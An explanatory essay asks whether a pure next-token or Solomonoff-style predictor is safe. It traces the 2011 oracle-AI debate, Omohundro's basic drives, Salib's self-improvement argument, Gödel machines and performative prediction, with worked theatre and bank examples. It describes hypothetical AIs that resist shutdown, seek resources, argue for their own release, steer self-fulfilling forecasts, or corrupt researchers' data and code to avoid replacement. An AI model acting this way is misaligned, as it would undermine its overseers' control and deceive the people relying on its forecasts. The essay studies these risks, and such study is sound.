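# Is a Pure Sequence Predictor Safe? Training Objectives, Inputs and Feedback from Outcomes

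## The claim and the machine it describes

A sequence predictor takes the elements of a sequence so far and outputs probabilities for the next one. The elements can be bits, daily temperatures or fragments of words. AI safety researchers have argued for years over whether a very powerful sequence predictor would be safe simply because it does nothing but predict. The idea is related to "oracle AI", a system that only answers questions. *Oracle AI*, Pablo's entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, says that the philosopher Nick Bostrom apparently proposed oracle AI.

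### The 2011 exchange

In April 2011, Karl published a short post, *Is it possible to build a safe oracle AI?*, on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. He imagined a fast predictor that came close to Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction. Its owners could feed it everything published so far by the Singularity Institute, a research group working on safe AI, and have it predict the institute's future papers. He hoped these would include the finished theory of how to make AI safe. He wrote that such a predictor "is not dangerous in itself". The rest of his post proposed building one by starting with a program that guesses the outputs of other programs tolerably well, using it to find a better guesser, checking the result and repeating.

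Karl did not mention earlier debates, but the commenters did. One complained that people kept proposing oracles, or question-answering AIs, from scratch, and quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008). That essay attacks the idea, mainly by arguing that a machine needs goals even to find answers. Another commenter replied that Yudkowsky was "just wrong", because an AI that approximates Solomonoff induction might be just a box that predicts the next bit, with no goal at all. If the box printed the mathematically correct probabilities, the commenter argued, it would not hide seizure-inducing patterns in them to manipulate its operator. The commenter did agree that reinforcement learning, which trains a system to collect reward, was frightening, because a strong enough system would manipulate people into rewarding it.

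The sentence at issue, which is the best-known wording of the claim, comes from a sceptic's reply to this defence. A user called roystgnr conceded that a box which only predicts the next bit "seems pretty innocuous", provided its creators had programmed it so well at the first attempt that they gave it no goal of improving itself. He thought this unlikely. Even then, he added, there were "probably still gotchas", which would begin when the box received data about the real-world results of its own predictions. When the defender of the box asked for a more technical version, roystgnr gave an argument from self-fulfilling predictions. The defender accepted it and added a note to the earlier comment saying that its connotations had been wrong.

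Others in the thread still disagreed. One commenter pointed out that a forecaster can already act on the world through its forecasts. Another thought that a machine able to predict a whole issue of a journal could also model a person well enough to write a persuasive case for its own release. A third thought the idea of a safe oracle appeals to people who picture a computer that reads a tape and writes an answer, with no contact with anyone in between. This commenter expected a real system to request clarification and resources. Karl replied that his machine could not request anything, because nobody would put questions to it in ordinary language.

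The idea also had supporters outside the forum. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, said in a May 2011 conversation that he saw no reason why a computer able to work out the consequences of different actions could not report them instead of acting on them (GiveWell, 2011). Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor to the Singularity Institute, replied that the calculation itself had to be safe, because a machine might, for example, turn the planet into computing hardware to produce its answer. That worry is relevant to a system that acts in order to find answers. The forum thread left open whether it is also relevant to a system that only applies a formula to its input.

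### How a predictor works and how to score it

The simplest predictor works on bits. It reads the zeros and ones so far and outputs the probability that the next bit is a 1. The penalty, called log loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the bit that actually came next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. A predictor that gives a 1 a probability of 90% has a loss of −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits, if the next bit is a 1, and −log₂ 0.1, or about 3.32 bits, if it is a 0. A forecast of 50% has a loss of exactly 1 bit either way. The loss is infinite when something happens that the predictor gave a probability of 0%, so a sensible predictor never gives any outcome a probability of 0%.

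How well a predictor can do depends on how much pattern its data contains. *Message Length*, an essay on prediction and compression, illustrates this with coins. No predictor can beat chance on a fair coin, but one can on a coin that comes up 1 with a frequency of 0.55. A predictor that knows the bias needs 0.993 bits per flip on average, while a fair-coin forecast needs 1, a difference of only about 7 bits in a thousand flips. Text, weather records and share prices contain far more intricate regularities than a biased coin, and a predictor improves its score by finding them.

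Log loss also rewards honesty, in that the expected loss is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability. Suppose the next bit has a 90% chance of being a 1. A forecast of 90% has an expected loss of 0.47 bits, compared with 0.68 bits for an overconfident 99% and 1 bit for a timid 50%. This holds as long as announcing the forecast doesn't change the probability, and much of the dispute depends on that condition.

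Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff published in the 1960s, is the ideal case. It considers every computer program that could have produced the sequence so far and lets each contribute to the forecast, with shorter programs counting for more. Formally, fix a universal computer and write x for the bits seen so far. The weight of x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x,

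and the probability that the next bit is a 1 is M(x1) / M(x), where x1 means x followed by a 1. (Strictly, the two probabilities need rescaling to add up to one, because some programs never print another bit.) Say that only two programs fit the data. One is 10 bits long and prints a 1 next; the other is 13 bits long and prints a 0. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/8,192, a ratio of eight to one, so the forecast is 8/9 for a 1. If a 0 comes, the shorter program drops out of the sum for good.

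The method can fairly be called "ideal" because its formula guarantees a limit on total error. If a 1,000-bit program generates the sequence, that program alone gives every stretch of the sequence a weight of at least 2^(−1,000), so the total log loss cannot exceed 1,000 bits, however long the sequence runs. After a limited amount of error, the forecasts are nearly perfect. But no computer can carry out the method, because the sum has infinitely many terms and no general procedure can tell which programs will run forever without printing the next bit. People can only build approximations. The defender of the box came to think that this mattered for safety, because a computable approximation may contain a model of itself, whereas an uncomputable predictor cannot be one of the programs in its own sum.

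Language models perform the same task with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, instead of bits. They output a probability for every token in a vocabulary of many thousands. If the model gave 25% to the token that comes next in the text, the loss is 2 bits. Training adjusts the model's parameters a little at a time to reduce the loss over a very large collection of text. This is offline training when the collection is fixed and the model's outputs cannot change it. A language model that has had only this training, with none on instructions or rewards, is a base model, and it is the closest thing in practice to the box of 2011. The chat assistants that most people use have had further training, so an argument about pure predictors does not cover them.

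Next-token prediction is harder than it looks. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* points out that anything a person writes counts as human text, while the model has to give as much probability as possible to what that particular person wrote next. Doing this well can require inferring who is writing and what they have in mind. Language models passed people at this task long ago. *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction* describes experiments in which humans did consistently worse than even a small model of roughly the size and quality of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model.

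### Influence, input feedback and training feedback

A predictor's outputs can affect the world, and then the predictor itself, in three ways that the debate tends to treat as one. *Influence* is the effect of a published prediction on the world, through the people or machines that act on it. *Input feedback* occurs when results of earlier predictions appear in the sequence the predictor reads. *Training feedback* occurs when results that the predictor's outputs helped to cause are used to adjust the predictor, or to select it over other predictors.

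A weather service's predictor might announce a 70% chance of rain for tomorrow. The forecast has influence, since people pack umbrellas and a farmer brings in the hay a day early, but it does not affect whether it rains. Tomorrow's rain gauge reading will enter the record that the predictor reads, but the forecast does not affect that reading either. There is input feedback only if the record also contains something the forecast does affect, such as umbrella sales. At the end of the year, the service may score several competing models against the gauge and keep the best one. This is selection by outcomes, but it involves no training feedback, because no model's forecasts helped cause the rain that decided its score.

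Suppose the same kind of machine announces a 30% chance that a certain bank will fail by Friday. Depositors read the forecast and withdraw their money, and on Friday the bank fails. The forecast has influenced the event it was about. If news of the failure goes into the data for next week's forecast about another bank, there is input feedback, because the first forecast helped to produce that data. If the developers also adjust the model towards whatever would have given the failure a higher probability, or keep it in preference to a rival that had put the chance at 2%, there is training feedback. They are then favouring a way of forecasting partly because of a failure that the forecast caused.

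Each link can be present without the others. A model with frozen parameters that reads the news every morning has input feedback but no training feedback. A model that sees only records from before its first forecast has no input feedback, even if its published forecasts move markets. A model can also answer isolated questions and never see the outcomes, while developers who do see them adjust it.

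Different arguments in the literature rely on different links. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* describes a hypothetical predictor whose operators repeatedly ask it the same question. Each time, it treats its previous answer as another fact about the world, until its answers stop changing. This involves only input feedback, with no reward. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues that judging an oracle on its accuracy gives it an incentive to give answers that make the world more predictable. This concerns training feedback if the evaluation shapes the system. roystgnr's 2011 warning conflated the two. He described a box that receives data about the results of its predictions, which is input feedback, and concluded that the instruction to find the most accurate approximation would become "a form of a real-world goal". Receiving data about results does not by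 itself give a fixed formula an incentive to influence them. The conclusion requires a further step, such as a search for accurate outputs that takes their effects into account, or a training process that does the searching.

### What "safe" can mean

Karl's phrase, "not dangerous in itself", is a narrower claim than "safe". Karl claims only that the system has no drive of its own, meaning that nothing in it works towards an end that people might have to resist. A broader claim is that the system's outputs do no harm. The bank forecast does harm even though the system has no drive, and an accurate answer that spreads a dangerous fact might too. The broadest claim is that people cannot do harm with the system even if they try.

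In one sentence, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, grants that owners could use an oracle selfishly or destructively and that the answers could be dangerous in themselves, then asks whether the oracle itself poses a risk. Most of the paper is about that last question. It also claims that groups with opposed values, from libertarians to communists, would agree that a safe oracle is one that stays confined and answers accurately. Such agreement is plausible only if the definition leaves out misuse. A commenter on *Why safe Oracle AI is easier than safe general AI*, a forum post with the same thesis, asked whose questions would be safe to answer and how long it would be before somebody asked for dangerous knowledge. An earlier commenter on *Dreams of Friendliness* imagined a user who asks even a well-meaning oracle how to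 take over the world and receives a plan that works.

Proof that a predictor has no drive of its own would therefore answer Karl's critics on one point, but it would not answer the commenter's question. Conversely, keeping the machine in a locked room and limiting access to a short list of approved users may prevent misuse without showing anything about what happens inside the machine.

### The argument in four premises

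The case for the innocuous box is easier to test when its steps stand apart:

1. The system's only task is prediction.
2. A system whose only task is prediction has no stake in outcomes.
3. A system with no stake in outcomes will not steer the world.
4. A system that does not steer the world is safe in practice.

In this report, a system has a *stake* in an outcome if the outcome affects how well the system achieves what it pursues. A system *steers* if its outputs depend on the effects they will have. A system can influence outcomes without steering them. For example, a weather forecast might empty the beaches, but it would have been the same if the beaches had stayed full.

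Premise 1 describes a particular machine, and it can fail in at least two ways. Designers may add a goal of self-improvement, which is why roystgnr excluded one. They may also train a system for prediction but get something else, if the training produces an inner optimiser, a process within the model that pursues a goal of its own.

Yudkowsky objects to premise 2 by arguing that answering questions already requires goals. Another objection to the premise, the argument from training feedback, is that a system shaped by the consequences of its own forecasts acquires goals about those consequences, even though nobody wrote such goals into its task. A defender of the box can reply by restricting the training so that no candidate predictor gains from the effects of its forecasts.

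Premise 3 faces several difficulties. If a forecast changes the event it is about, more than one forecast may come true once announced, and whichever one the machine prints helps determine what happens. This may be so even if the machine is indifferent between them. In Solomonoff induction, according to *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, some of the short programs in the sum simulate whole universes whose inhabitants have preferences and could try to shape the predictions. Something inside the predictor would then have a stake in the predictions even though the predictor itself had none. The choice of input raises a related problem, since a machine that predicts how a scheming author's text continues will print what the schemer would write.

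Four dangers are relevant to premise 4: misuse, harmful but accurate answers, excessive reliance on forecasts, and connecting a predictor to software that acts on its output. They would remain even if the first three premises were certain.

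## Whether predicting is a goal, and what self-improvement adds

Three years before Karl's post, Yudkowsky disputed the premise that a system whose only task is prediction has no stake in outcomes. *Dreams of Friendliness* argues that nearly every way of filling a computer's memory produces nonsense, so a machine that reliably gives correct answers to hard questions requires what Yudkowsky calls optimisation. The machine has to plan what to learn, condense what it observes, pick one reply out of all possible replies, and improve its own code until it can do these things. Yudkowsky concludes that the machine needs a goal of answering questions, and that this goal creates subgoals of choosing efficient methods, acquiring information and improving the code.

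Yudkowsky thinks people overlook this because they rarely notice their own goals. A woman who glances at her watch and tells a stranger that it is 7:30 isn't aware of pursuing a goal. Yet she wanted to answer, and could only do so because she had bought a watch and, as a child, learned to turn her head and look. He also holds that strong optimisation is dangerous even when its aim sounds modest. Natural selection shaped humans only for leaving descendants, and humans went on to alter much of the Earth's land.

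The defender of the box answered in 2011 that a device printing Solomonoff probabilities only evaluates a formula. Another commenter in *Is it possible to build a safe oracle AI?* thought the word "goal" was a distraction. This commenter wrote that a laptop has no goal of showing its owner a website but follows its programming, and that an advanced predictor programmed to give an answer would likewise get whatever information it needed, by any means. The defender objected that this assumed a particular kind of machine, and argued that a program that searches a tree of chess positions will not hit its opponent with a rook, however well it searches or however "strongly" it wants to win.

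Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, had used a chess machine to argue the opposite. In a conference talk in March 2008, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he said that unless its designers were very careful, a chess robot would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. A robot that is off plays no more chess, so being off is a very bad outcome by its own standard.

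The two chess examples are compatible because they describe different machines. The defender's program chooses among legal moves and scores them by the positions they lead to. Omohundro's robot chooses among actions in the world and scores them by how much chess will result. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a post on the blog of a research project (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018), makes the same distinction. It argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only inside the search space its designers defined, but grants that a program whose search space included the world might well find Omohundro's tactics.

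A general predictor fits neither example neatly. The chess program is harmless partly because nothing in it represents a power switch or an opponent's face. A predictor trained on the news and the scientific literature does represent such things, because it has to forecast them. Any argument that it is safe must therefore rest on how it arrives at its outputs.

### Three senses of "goal"

"Goal" can mean a specification, a search or a preference, and much of the disagreement comes from sliding between them.

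A specification is a condition that the output meets. A pocket calculator that correctly multiplies two ten-digit numbers meets a demanding specification, since a random string of twenty digits would be right about once in 10^20 tries. Yudkowsky measures optimisation by the size of the target relative to the space of possible outputs, and the calculator's answer scores highly on that measure. But nobody expects the calculator to acquire resources, because engineers did the optimising when they designed it and the device only carries out the steps.

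A search is a procedure inside the computation that generates candidates, scores them and keeps the best. Chess programs do this with moves. Their search can be very strong and still consider only moves.

A system has a preference over states of the world when it picks its outputs by what it expects them to bring about. Omohundro's robot has such a preference. So does AIXI, an idealised agent that uses Solomonoff's weighting of programs to forecast the results of its actions and then takes the actions with the highest expected reward. The defender of the box called AIXI the only rigorously formulated dangerous AI he knew of, and called its "close cousin" Solomonoff induction safe. Both model the world in the same way, but AIXI also chooses actions by their consequences.

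Yudkowsky's opening steps establish only a specification, but the subgoals that make his conclusion alarming, such as acquiring more computers, require a preference. Commenters on his essay discussed this gap in 2008. One of them, Shane, described a machine that takes in data, updates a huge probability distribution and halts, and compared it to "a really fancy version of GZIP", a common program for compressing files. Another, Vladimir, replied that assembling accurate beliefs is a narrow target like any other and so brings the usual subgoal of acquiring resources. He later admitted that he was missing part of the explanation. He wrote that an ordinary PC can run a complicated algorithm that hits a narrow target and be as dangerous as a rock, whereas some kinds of AI would try to compute outside the machine they run on. He guessed that the dangerous kind models the world well enough to treat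 its own hardware and its surroundings as parts of one process.

Part of Yudkowsky's case still holds despite this distinction. He says that an AI needs goals "in order to decide how to think", and something like this is true of any predictor that people can build. Solomonoff's formula sums over every program, so it never has to choose. A practical approximation has limited time, say one second, in which it can try a thousand short programs briefly or ten long ones thoroughly. It needs a rule for choosing, and a good rule estimates which option will improve the forecast more, which makes the choice a search over ways to use the second. This search would become a preference over states of the world if the options also included renting another server, or talking the operator into buying one, and the rule used the predictor's knowledge of the world to rank them.

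Yudkowsky's argument doesn't show that a strong predictor must have the longer list of options, and the defender's argument doesn't show that a real one would lack it. The ideal box has no preference by definition. One commenter in the 2011 thread remarked that Solomonoff induction does not attempt to minimise its errors. It provably makes few errors, but the formula contains no step that tries out forecasts and keeps those that will do best. Whether a real machine also lacks a preference depends on its design and, for a trained model, whose inner workings nobody designed in detail, on what the training produced.

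### Why a wish to improve might lead to resources

roystgnr called the box innocuous only on the condition that its creators gave it no self-improvement goals. The usual reason for fearing such goals comes from Omohundro (2008), the paper behind the chess-robot talk. He considers a system that looks ahead and takes the actions most likely to meet its goals. One kind of action is to alter its own software or hardware. Such changes last, so a small gain is worth a large effort. If a system expects to work for 1,000 days and can spend ten of them making itself 5% faster, it will get through about 1,040 days' worth of work. Omohundro concludes that almost all AIs will want to understand and improve themselves.

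Some improvements consist of adding hardware, which takes money, electricity and materials. Omohundro also argues that space, time, energy and matter are useful for almost any goal, whether or not the system uses them to improve itself. In the talk, he considers keeping a system away from its own code, or giving it a revulsion against changing itself. He predicts that it would try to get around either barrier, perhaps by building another agent to make the changes.

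In this argument, a machine with almost any preference about the world and enough foresight would want to improve itself, even if nobody programmed that wish into it. This weakens roystgnr's condition. Tim, another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, imagined an oracle whose utility function, the measure of how much it values each outcome, counted the verified correct predictions it had made to date. Such a machine would have reason to improve itself and to avoid being switched off, even if its creators had left out any goal of self-improvement.

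Omohundro's argument does not apply to a machine that has no preferences about the world. He defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by acting in the world, and Shane's halting program does not do this. The argument could apply to an intermediate case, where the designers start with a harmless formula and add an instruction to become as accurate as possible. That instruction is about a physical machine, and if the system pursues it by choosing actions in the world, getting more hardware is an obvious way to improve accuracy. Even then, the step from having a goal to seeking power is open to dispute. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, challenges the general claim that agents with many different aims will converge on power as a goal.

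### Whether an AI would want to improve itself

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, disputes Omohundro's conclusion on different grounds in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He accepts the standard reasons for people to fear a highly capable AI and argues that the AI should fear its own successors for the same reasons. He imagines an AI that makes paper clips and builds a more capable version of itself. If it gives the successor its own objective, and that objective counts only the clips a system makes itself, the two will compete for metal and the successor will win.

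Salib argues that giving an AI and its improved successor the same objective does not solve the problem, because a trained system may pursue something that merely went along with reward during training. He cites an AI that researchers rewarded for opening chests in a game where each chest needed a key and keys were scarce. In a new setting with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys, though half were useless. Similarly, an AI trained to make paper clips might come to value bending metal, while its improved successor might come to value casting it. The successor would then be a failure and a threat by the original's standards.

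Whether an AI would hold back for this reason depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognising the danger, improving itself, and making an improved version keep its goals (alignment). Salib expects them in that order because each seems to require most of what the previous one does and something more. Most people can follow the argument for AI risk, few can advance machine learning research, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI that gained the abilities in this order would see the danger before it could improve itself, and would wait until it had solved alignment. Salib therefore predicts a plateau at roughly human-level capability, if the AIs have a say in it.

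The weak point in Salib's argument is the range of improvements it has to cover. A system that only wants to run faster can buy more processors without changing its goals. Salib calls this kind of improvement relatively limited and low-risk. He suggests that even a large change in speed might alter what a system values, but this is much more speculative than his point about retraining. His argument also gives developers little reassurance, because he suggests that AIs afraid of being replaced might corrupt researchers' data and put bugs in their code to stop people from building better AIs.

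Salib's argument has little bearing on whether a pure predictor would seek or refuse improvement. He says his case concerns systems that pursue their goals as rational actors, and that a system without even a basic model of its own goals could not follow the pattern he describes. A predictor with no preferences has no reason to do either. Salib also notes that people might use narrow AI systems, with no awareness of their situation, to improve AI. He calls this a serious danger but does not count it as self-improvement.

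### A self-improver that needs proof

The defender of the box answered the fear of self-improvement differently, writing that most self-improving systems he could imagine rigorously were not scary. His example was the Gödel machine, a theoretical design from Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003). The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a proof searcher. It also holds axioms describing its hardware, its initial code, what its designers know about the environment, and the utility function it should maximise. The proof searcher looks for new code together with a proof that switching to it now gives higher utility than leaving everything as it is. When it finds both, the machine switches to the new code, which may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

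"Leaving everything as it is" includes continuing to search and possibly finding a better rewrite later. A proof that switching now is better therefore also proves that switching is better than waiting, and Schmidhuber calls the resulting change globally optimal. However, the machine must skip every improvement whose value it cannot prove, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some such improvements may exist even for a machine with unlimited computing power.

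This design goes some way towards meeting Salib's worry, since the utility function is explicit and each rewrite comes with a proof that it serves that function. It doesn't make the function harmless. Schmidhuber's typical example is the expected sum of future rewards,

u = E[r(now) + … + r(T)],

where r is the reward at each moment and T is the end of the machine's life. He adds that the formula takes into account the possibility of extending that life through suitable actions. Suppose the machine predicts bits, gets one point for each correct one and expects to be right 90% of the time. Another thousand bits are then worth 900 points, so a rewrite that provably kept the machine running longer would count as an improvement. If the reward were minus the log loss instead, each further bit would cost about 0.47 points on average, and the machine would gain by stopping early. In both versions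 it has a stake in its own lifespan, although the task is only prediction.

Other utility functions avoid this. A Gödel machine could have the task of factorising one large number within a fixed number of steps, with axioms that cover only its own memory and arithmetic. It could not prove anything about its operators, because its axioms would not cover them. The Gödel machine therefore supports the defender's claim that self-improvement need not be frightening only for designs in which neither the utility function nor the axioms refer to the outside world.

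### Karl's scheme, in which people do the improving

In Karl's own proposal, people use a passable "program predictor", which guesses the outputs of programs, to find a better one, so no machine has improvement as a goal. An accurate program predictor would make it possible to approximate Solomonoff induction in reasonable time. In each round, the operators ask the current predictor which program shorter than N bits and finishing within T steps would be the best program predictor. They then run the program it names and check its accuracy.

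They need the old predictor for this because they cannot try every candidate. There are about 10^30 programs shorter than 100 bits, and a useful predictor would be far longer. A commenter asked how anyone could measure a candidate's accuracy without already having a good predictor. Karl answered that, in principle, one could run all programs up to some length for an enormous number of steps and compare their outputs with the candidate's predictions. No one can carry out this calculation, so the old predictor has to predict its result.

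The commenter objected that using a flawed predictor to judge candidates gives no incentive to correct its flaws. Suppose the old predictor is right about 80 of 100 test programs and confidently wrong about the other 20. Candidate A makes the same mistakes and candidate B makes none, so their true scores are 80 and 100. The old predictor would score them against its own guesses, giving A 100 and B 80, and would recommend A.

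Karl replied that his predictor need not predict perfect accuracy for itself. If someone asked how many programs it would get right, it could give a number well below the total. This answers part of the objection. A predictor that is uncertain about the 20 hard programs might still identify B's method as reliable, much as a person can trust a calculator for sums they cannot do in their head. But the scheme can correct confident errors only through Karl's last step, in which the operators check the new predictor against real outputs. They can do this for programs that finish in a reasonable time. For programs that no one can run to the end, which are the ones that make the predictor valuable, they have to assume that accuracy on the easy cases carries over. Another commenter suggested a simpler test, measuring how well each candidate compresses the output of simple machines with random settings.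 That also gives a true score, but only on the cases tested.

None of this requires the predictor to have a goal. It answers a question about programs, and Karl specifies that the programs only calculate an output and have no side effects. The people running the scheme decide to ask the question, run the resulting program and ask again. A box can therefore satisfy roystgnr's condition and still become far more powerful within a few rounds. The operators also can't tell from a high accuracy score how the winning program works inside, so each round they have to ask again whether the machine only predicts.

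The condition removes one motive for gaining resources, a programmed wish to improve, but it doesn't limit what the developers do. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay had proposed that people should make the improvements themselves, so as not to lose control of the process. Shane thought his passive machine was harmless in itself, but he expected the people improving it to cause trouble. They would notice that a small modification, letting the machine collect its own data, would make its predictions much better, and after a few such modifications it would no longer be passive. Retraining the machine on the results of its published forecasts would also be tempting. Some dangers, such as a bank run set off by a forecast, could arise without any improvement to the machine.

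## What changes when predictions affect what is predicted

In 2011 roystgnr gave two reasons why a box that only predicts might become dangerous once it received data about the results of its predictions. One was that accurate prediction is easier in a more predictable world. An approximation is typically more accurate when what it approximates varies less, and roystgnr remarked that the future would vary much less without "all those random humans mucking it up". When the box's defender answered that it only applied a formula, roystgnr replied that its builders would still want as much accuracy as possible for a given amount of computing, and that changing the world is one way to get it.

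His other reason, the one that persuaded the defender, applies even to a machine with unlimited computing power. Suppose a machine has found a rule that predicts each day's figure from those of earlier days. Its owners publish its forecast for day five, and people act on it. The day-five figure now also depends on the forecast, so the old rule stops working, and the machine has to look for forecasts that stay correct after people hear them. roystgnr thought this could change the answers a great deal. For example, if a machine announces that a world war is likely, governments that believe it have a motive to arm or strike first.

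Whether either argument works depends on how people train the machine.

### Predictions that stay correct once announced

Let p be the probability that a forecaster announces for an event, and let f(p) be the true probability after the announcement, where f is called the reaction function. f is flat for tomorrow's rain, which no forecast affects, and slopes upwards for a bank failure. A prediction is self-consistent if f(p) = p, meaning it is still correct once announced.

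In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, who was writing about election polls, showed that a public forecast of human behaviour can be correct even when people react to it. Social scientists had doubted this because they thought a forecaster who allowed for the public's reaction would have to publish a different forecast, the public would react to that one too, and the corrections would never end. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) explains that both papers relied on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem and needed only two conditions. The quantities must stay within bounds, and the reaction must be continuous, so that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

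For a single probability, the proof is short. If the forecaster announces p = 0, the true probability f(p) is at least 0, so f(p) − p is at least 0. If the forecaster announces p = 1, f(p) is at most 1, so f(p) − p is at most 0. If f is continuous, f(p) − p must therefore equal 0 for some p from 0 to 1, and at that point f(p) = p. The proof does not involve a chain of corrections, as Grunberg and Modigliani stressed in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), a reply to a critic who had read their theorem as describing an endless one.

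A forecaster may know that a correct forecast exists and still be unable to find it. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster would need to know the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe the forecast, and might never learn it. The existence result also has limits. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the prediction uses a very narrow class of data. By contrast, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, a 2025 conference paper, claims that one can always predict social events accurately and efficiently, however the predictions influence the data. It draws on outcome indistinguishability, a standard that forecasts meet if a chosen set of statistical tests cannot distinguish them from the true probabilities.

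### Three training regimes

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the problem into machine learning. Its opening example is a bank that charges a high interest rate to an applicant who looks likely to default. The high rate then makes default more likely. With the paper's definitions, we can state exactly how three kinds of training differ. Let L(p, q) be the expected loss from announcing p when the true probability is q.

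- Offline training chooses the p that minimises L(p, q₀), where q₀ is the frequency of the event in a fixed dataset.
- Repeated retraining starts from some forecast p₀ and, in each round, chooses as p₍ₜ₊₁₎ the p that minimises L(p, f(pₜ)).
- Training that counts influence chooses the p that minimises L(p, f(p)).

The formula for retraining differs by one symbol from the formula that includes the forecast's influence on the event. In retraining, the previous forecast has already fixed the true probability, so the learner only finds the forecast that fits it. When the formula includes that influence, changing the forecast also changes the probability of the event, so the learner can lower its loss by making the event easier to predict.

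Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining on the data it has influenced produces the same model. For a single probability and a loss that rewards honesty, stability is the same as self-consistency. A performatively optimal prediction has the lowest expected loss when its effect on the outcome is taken into account. Perdomo and colleagues show that neither stability nor optimality implies the other.

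### One forecast under each regime

Suppose a website forecasts the probability that a theatre will sell out each night, and people like going to shows that others want to see. The reaction function f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p gives the probability of a sell-out when the site announces p. The theatre sells out on 10% of nights if the site announces 0%, and on 90% of nights if it announces 100%. Before the site existed, the theatre sold out on 30% of nights.

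The loss is squared error, (y − p)², where y is 1 if the theatre sells out and 0 if it does not. The expected loss has two parts:

f(p)(1 − f(p)) + (p − f(p))².

The left-hand part measures how unpredictable the event is. It is largest when the true probability is 50% and falls to zero when the outcome is certain. The right-hand part measures how far the forecast is from the truth. If f is flat, a forecaster can reduce only the right-hand part, and does so by being honest. When the forecast influences the outcome, it affects both parts.

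Offline training on the old records gives a forecast of 0.3. Once the site publishes it, the true probability rises to 0.34, so the forecast is slightly too low, and the training does not correct this error.

If the developers retrain the model on each new batch of results, the forecast moves from 0.3 to 0.34, then to 0.372 and 0.398. Its distance from 0.5 shrinks by a fifth each time and is less than 0.01 after 14 rounds. At 0.5 the forecast is self-consistent. The expected loss rises from 0.226 to 0.25 even though the forecasts become accurate, because the event becomes less predictable. The theatre now sells out on half its nights, although no step of the training favoured larger audiences.

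When the expected loss includes the prediction's influence on the outcome, it simplifies to 0.1 + 0.6p − 0.6p². This is highest at p = 0.5, which is the only self-consistent prediction. The best forecasts are 0 and 1, each with an expected loss of 0.1. If the site announces that a sell-out is impossible, the theatre still sells out on one night in ten, so the forecast is false. It scores well because the announcement makes the outcome more predictable, with no sell-out on nine nights in ten.

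| Training | Forecast | True probability after the announcement | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.226 |
| Repeated retraining, once settled | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Counting influence | 0 or 1 | 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.1 |

Under log loss, the best forecast is still false but less extreme. A forecast of 0 would incur an infinite loss on the first sold-out night, so the optimum moves to about 0.04 or 0.96. When the forecast is 0.04, the true probability is about 0.13, more than three times as high. The expected loss is 0.66 bits, compared with 1 bit for the accurate forecast of 0.5.

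### When retraining settles down

The theatre forecast converges because the public's reaction is fairly weak. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a single stable point if the loss function is smooth and strongly curved and the data do not respond too strongly to the model. For squared error and a single probability, retraining converges if the slope of f stays below 1 in absolute value, and in the theatre example it is 0.8. If f(p) = 1 − p instead, a prediction of 0.5 is self-consistent, but a model that starts at 0.3 alternates between 0.3 and 0.7 without getting closer to 0.5, which is the regress that worried social scientists before 1954.

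They also describe a case with no self-consistent prediction, in which police prevent a robbery whenever its announced probability is 50% or more and otherwise let it happen. Every forecast would be wrong, and retraining would make the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 forever. The 1954 theorem does not apply because the reaction function jumps at 50%.

When retraining converges, the result may not be close to the performative optimum. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it is close when influence is weak relative to the curvature of the loss. In the theatre example, the guarantee only limits the gap to 0.8, and the actual gap is 0.5. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that an optimal model need not have the lowest loss on the data it produces. For example, announcing 0 is optimal for the site even though a forecast of 0.1 would fit the resulting nights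 better, because announcing 0.1 would raise the sell-out rate and increase the loss.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, note that the results of retraining can be far from optimal, and develop algorithms that deliberately include the model's influence on outcomes in the loss they minimise. A lender that wants fewer defaults might reasonably use this method. The same method would reward false forecasts in a machine that people trust to report honest probabilities.

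### Two correct answers about a bank

Suppose a forecast that a bank is at low risk reassures depositors and makes the probability of failure 0.05, while a forecast of high risk frightens them and makes it 0.95. Predictions of 5% and 95% are then both self-consistent. They have the same expected squared error, 0.0475, and the same expected log loss, about 0.29 bits, so a score for accuracy gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Which one the predictor outputs, and therefore whether the bank is likely to survive, may depend on its starting value, on rounding or on the order in which it tries the options.

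*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives a smoother version, in which a newspaper's AI forecasts the probability of a bank run and there are self-consistent predictions at 10%, 60% and 90%. Under the paper's reaction function, retraining moves the forecast down to 10% if it starts below 60%, and up to 90% if it starts above 60%. Whether the initial estimate is 59% or 61% can therefore determine whether the bank is likely to survive.

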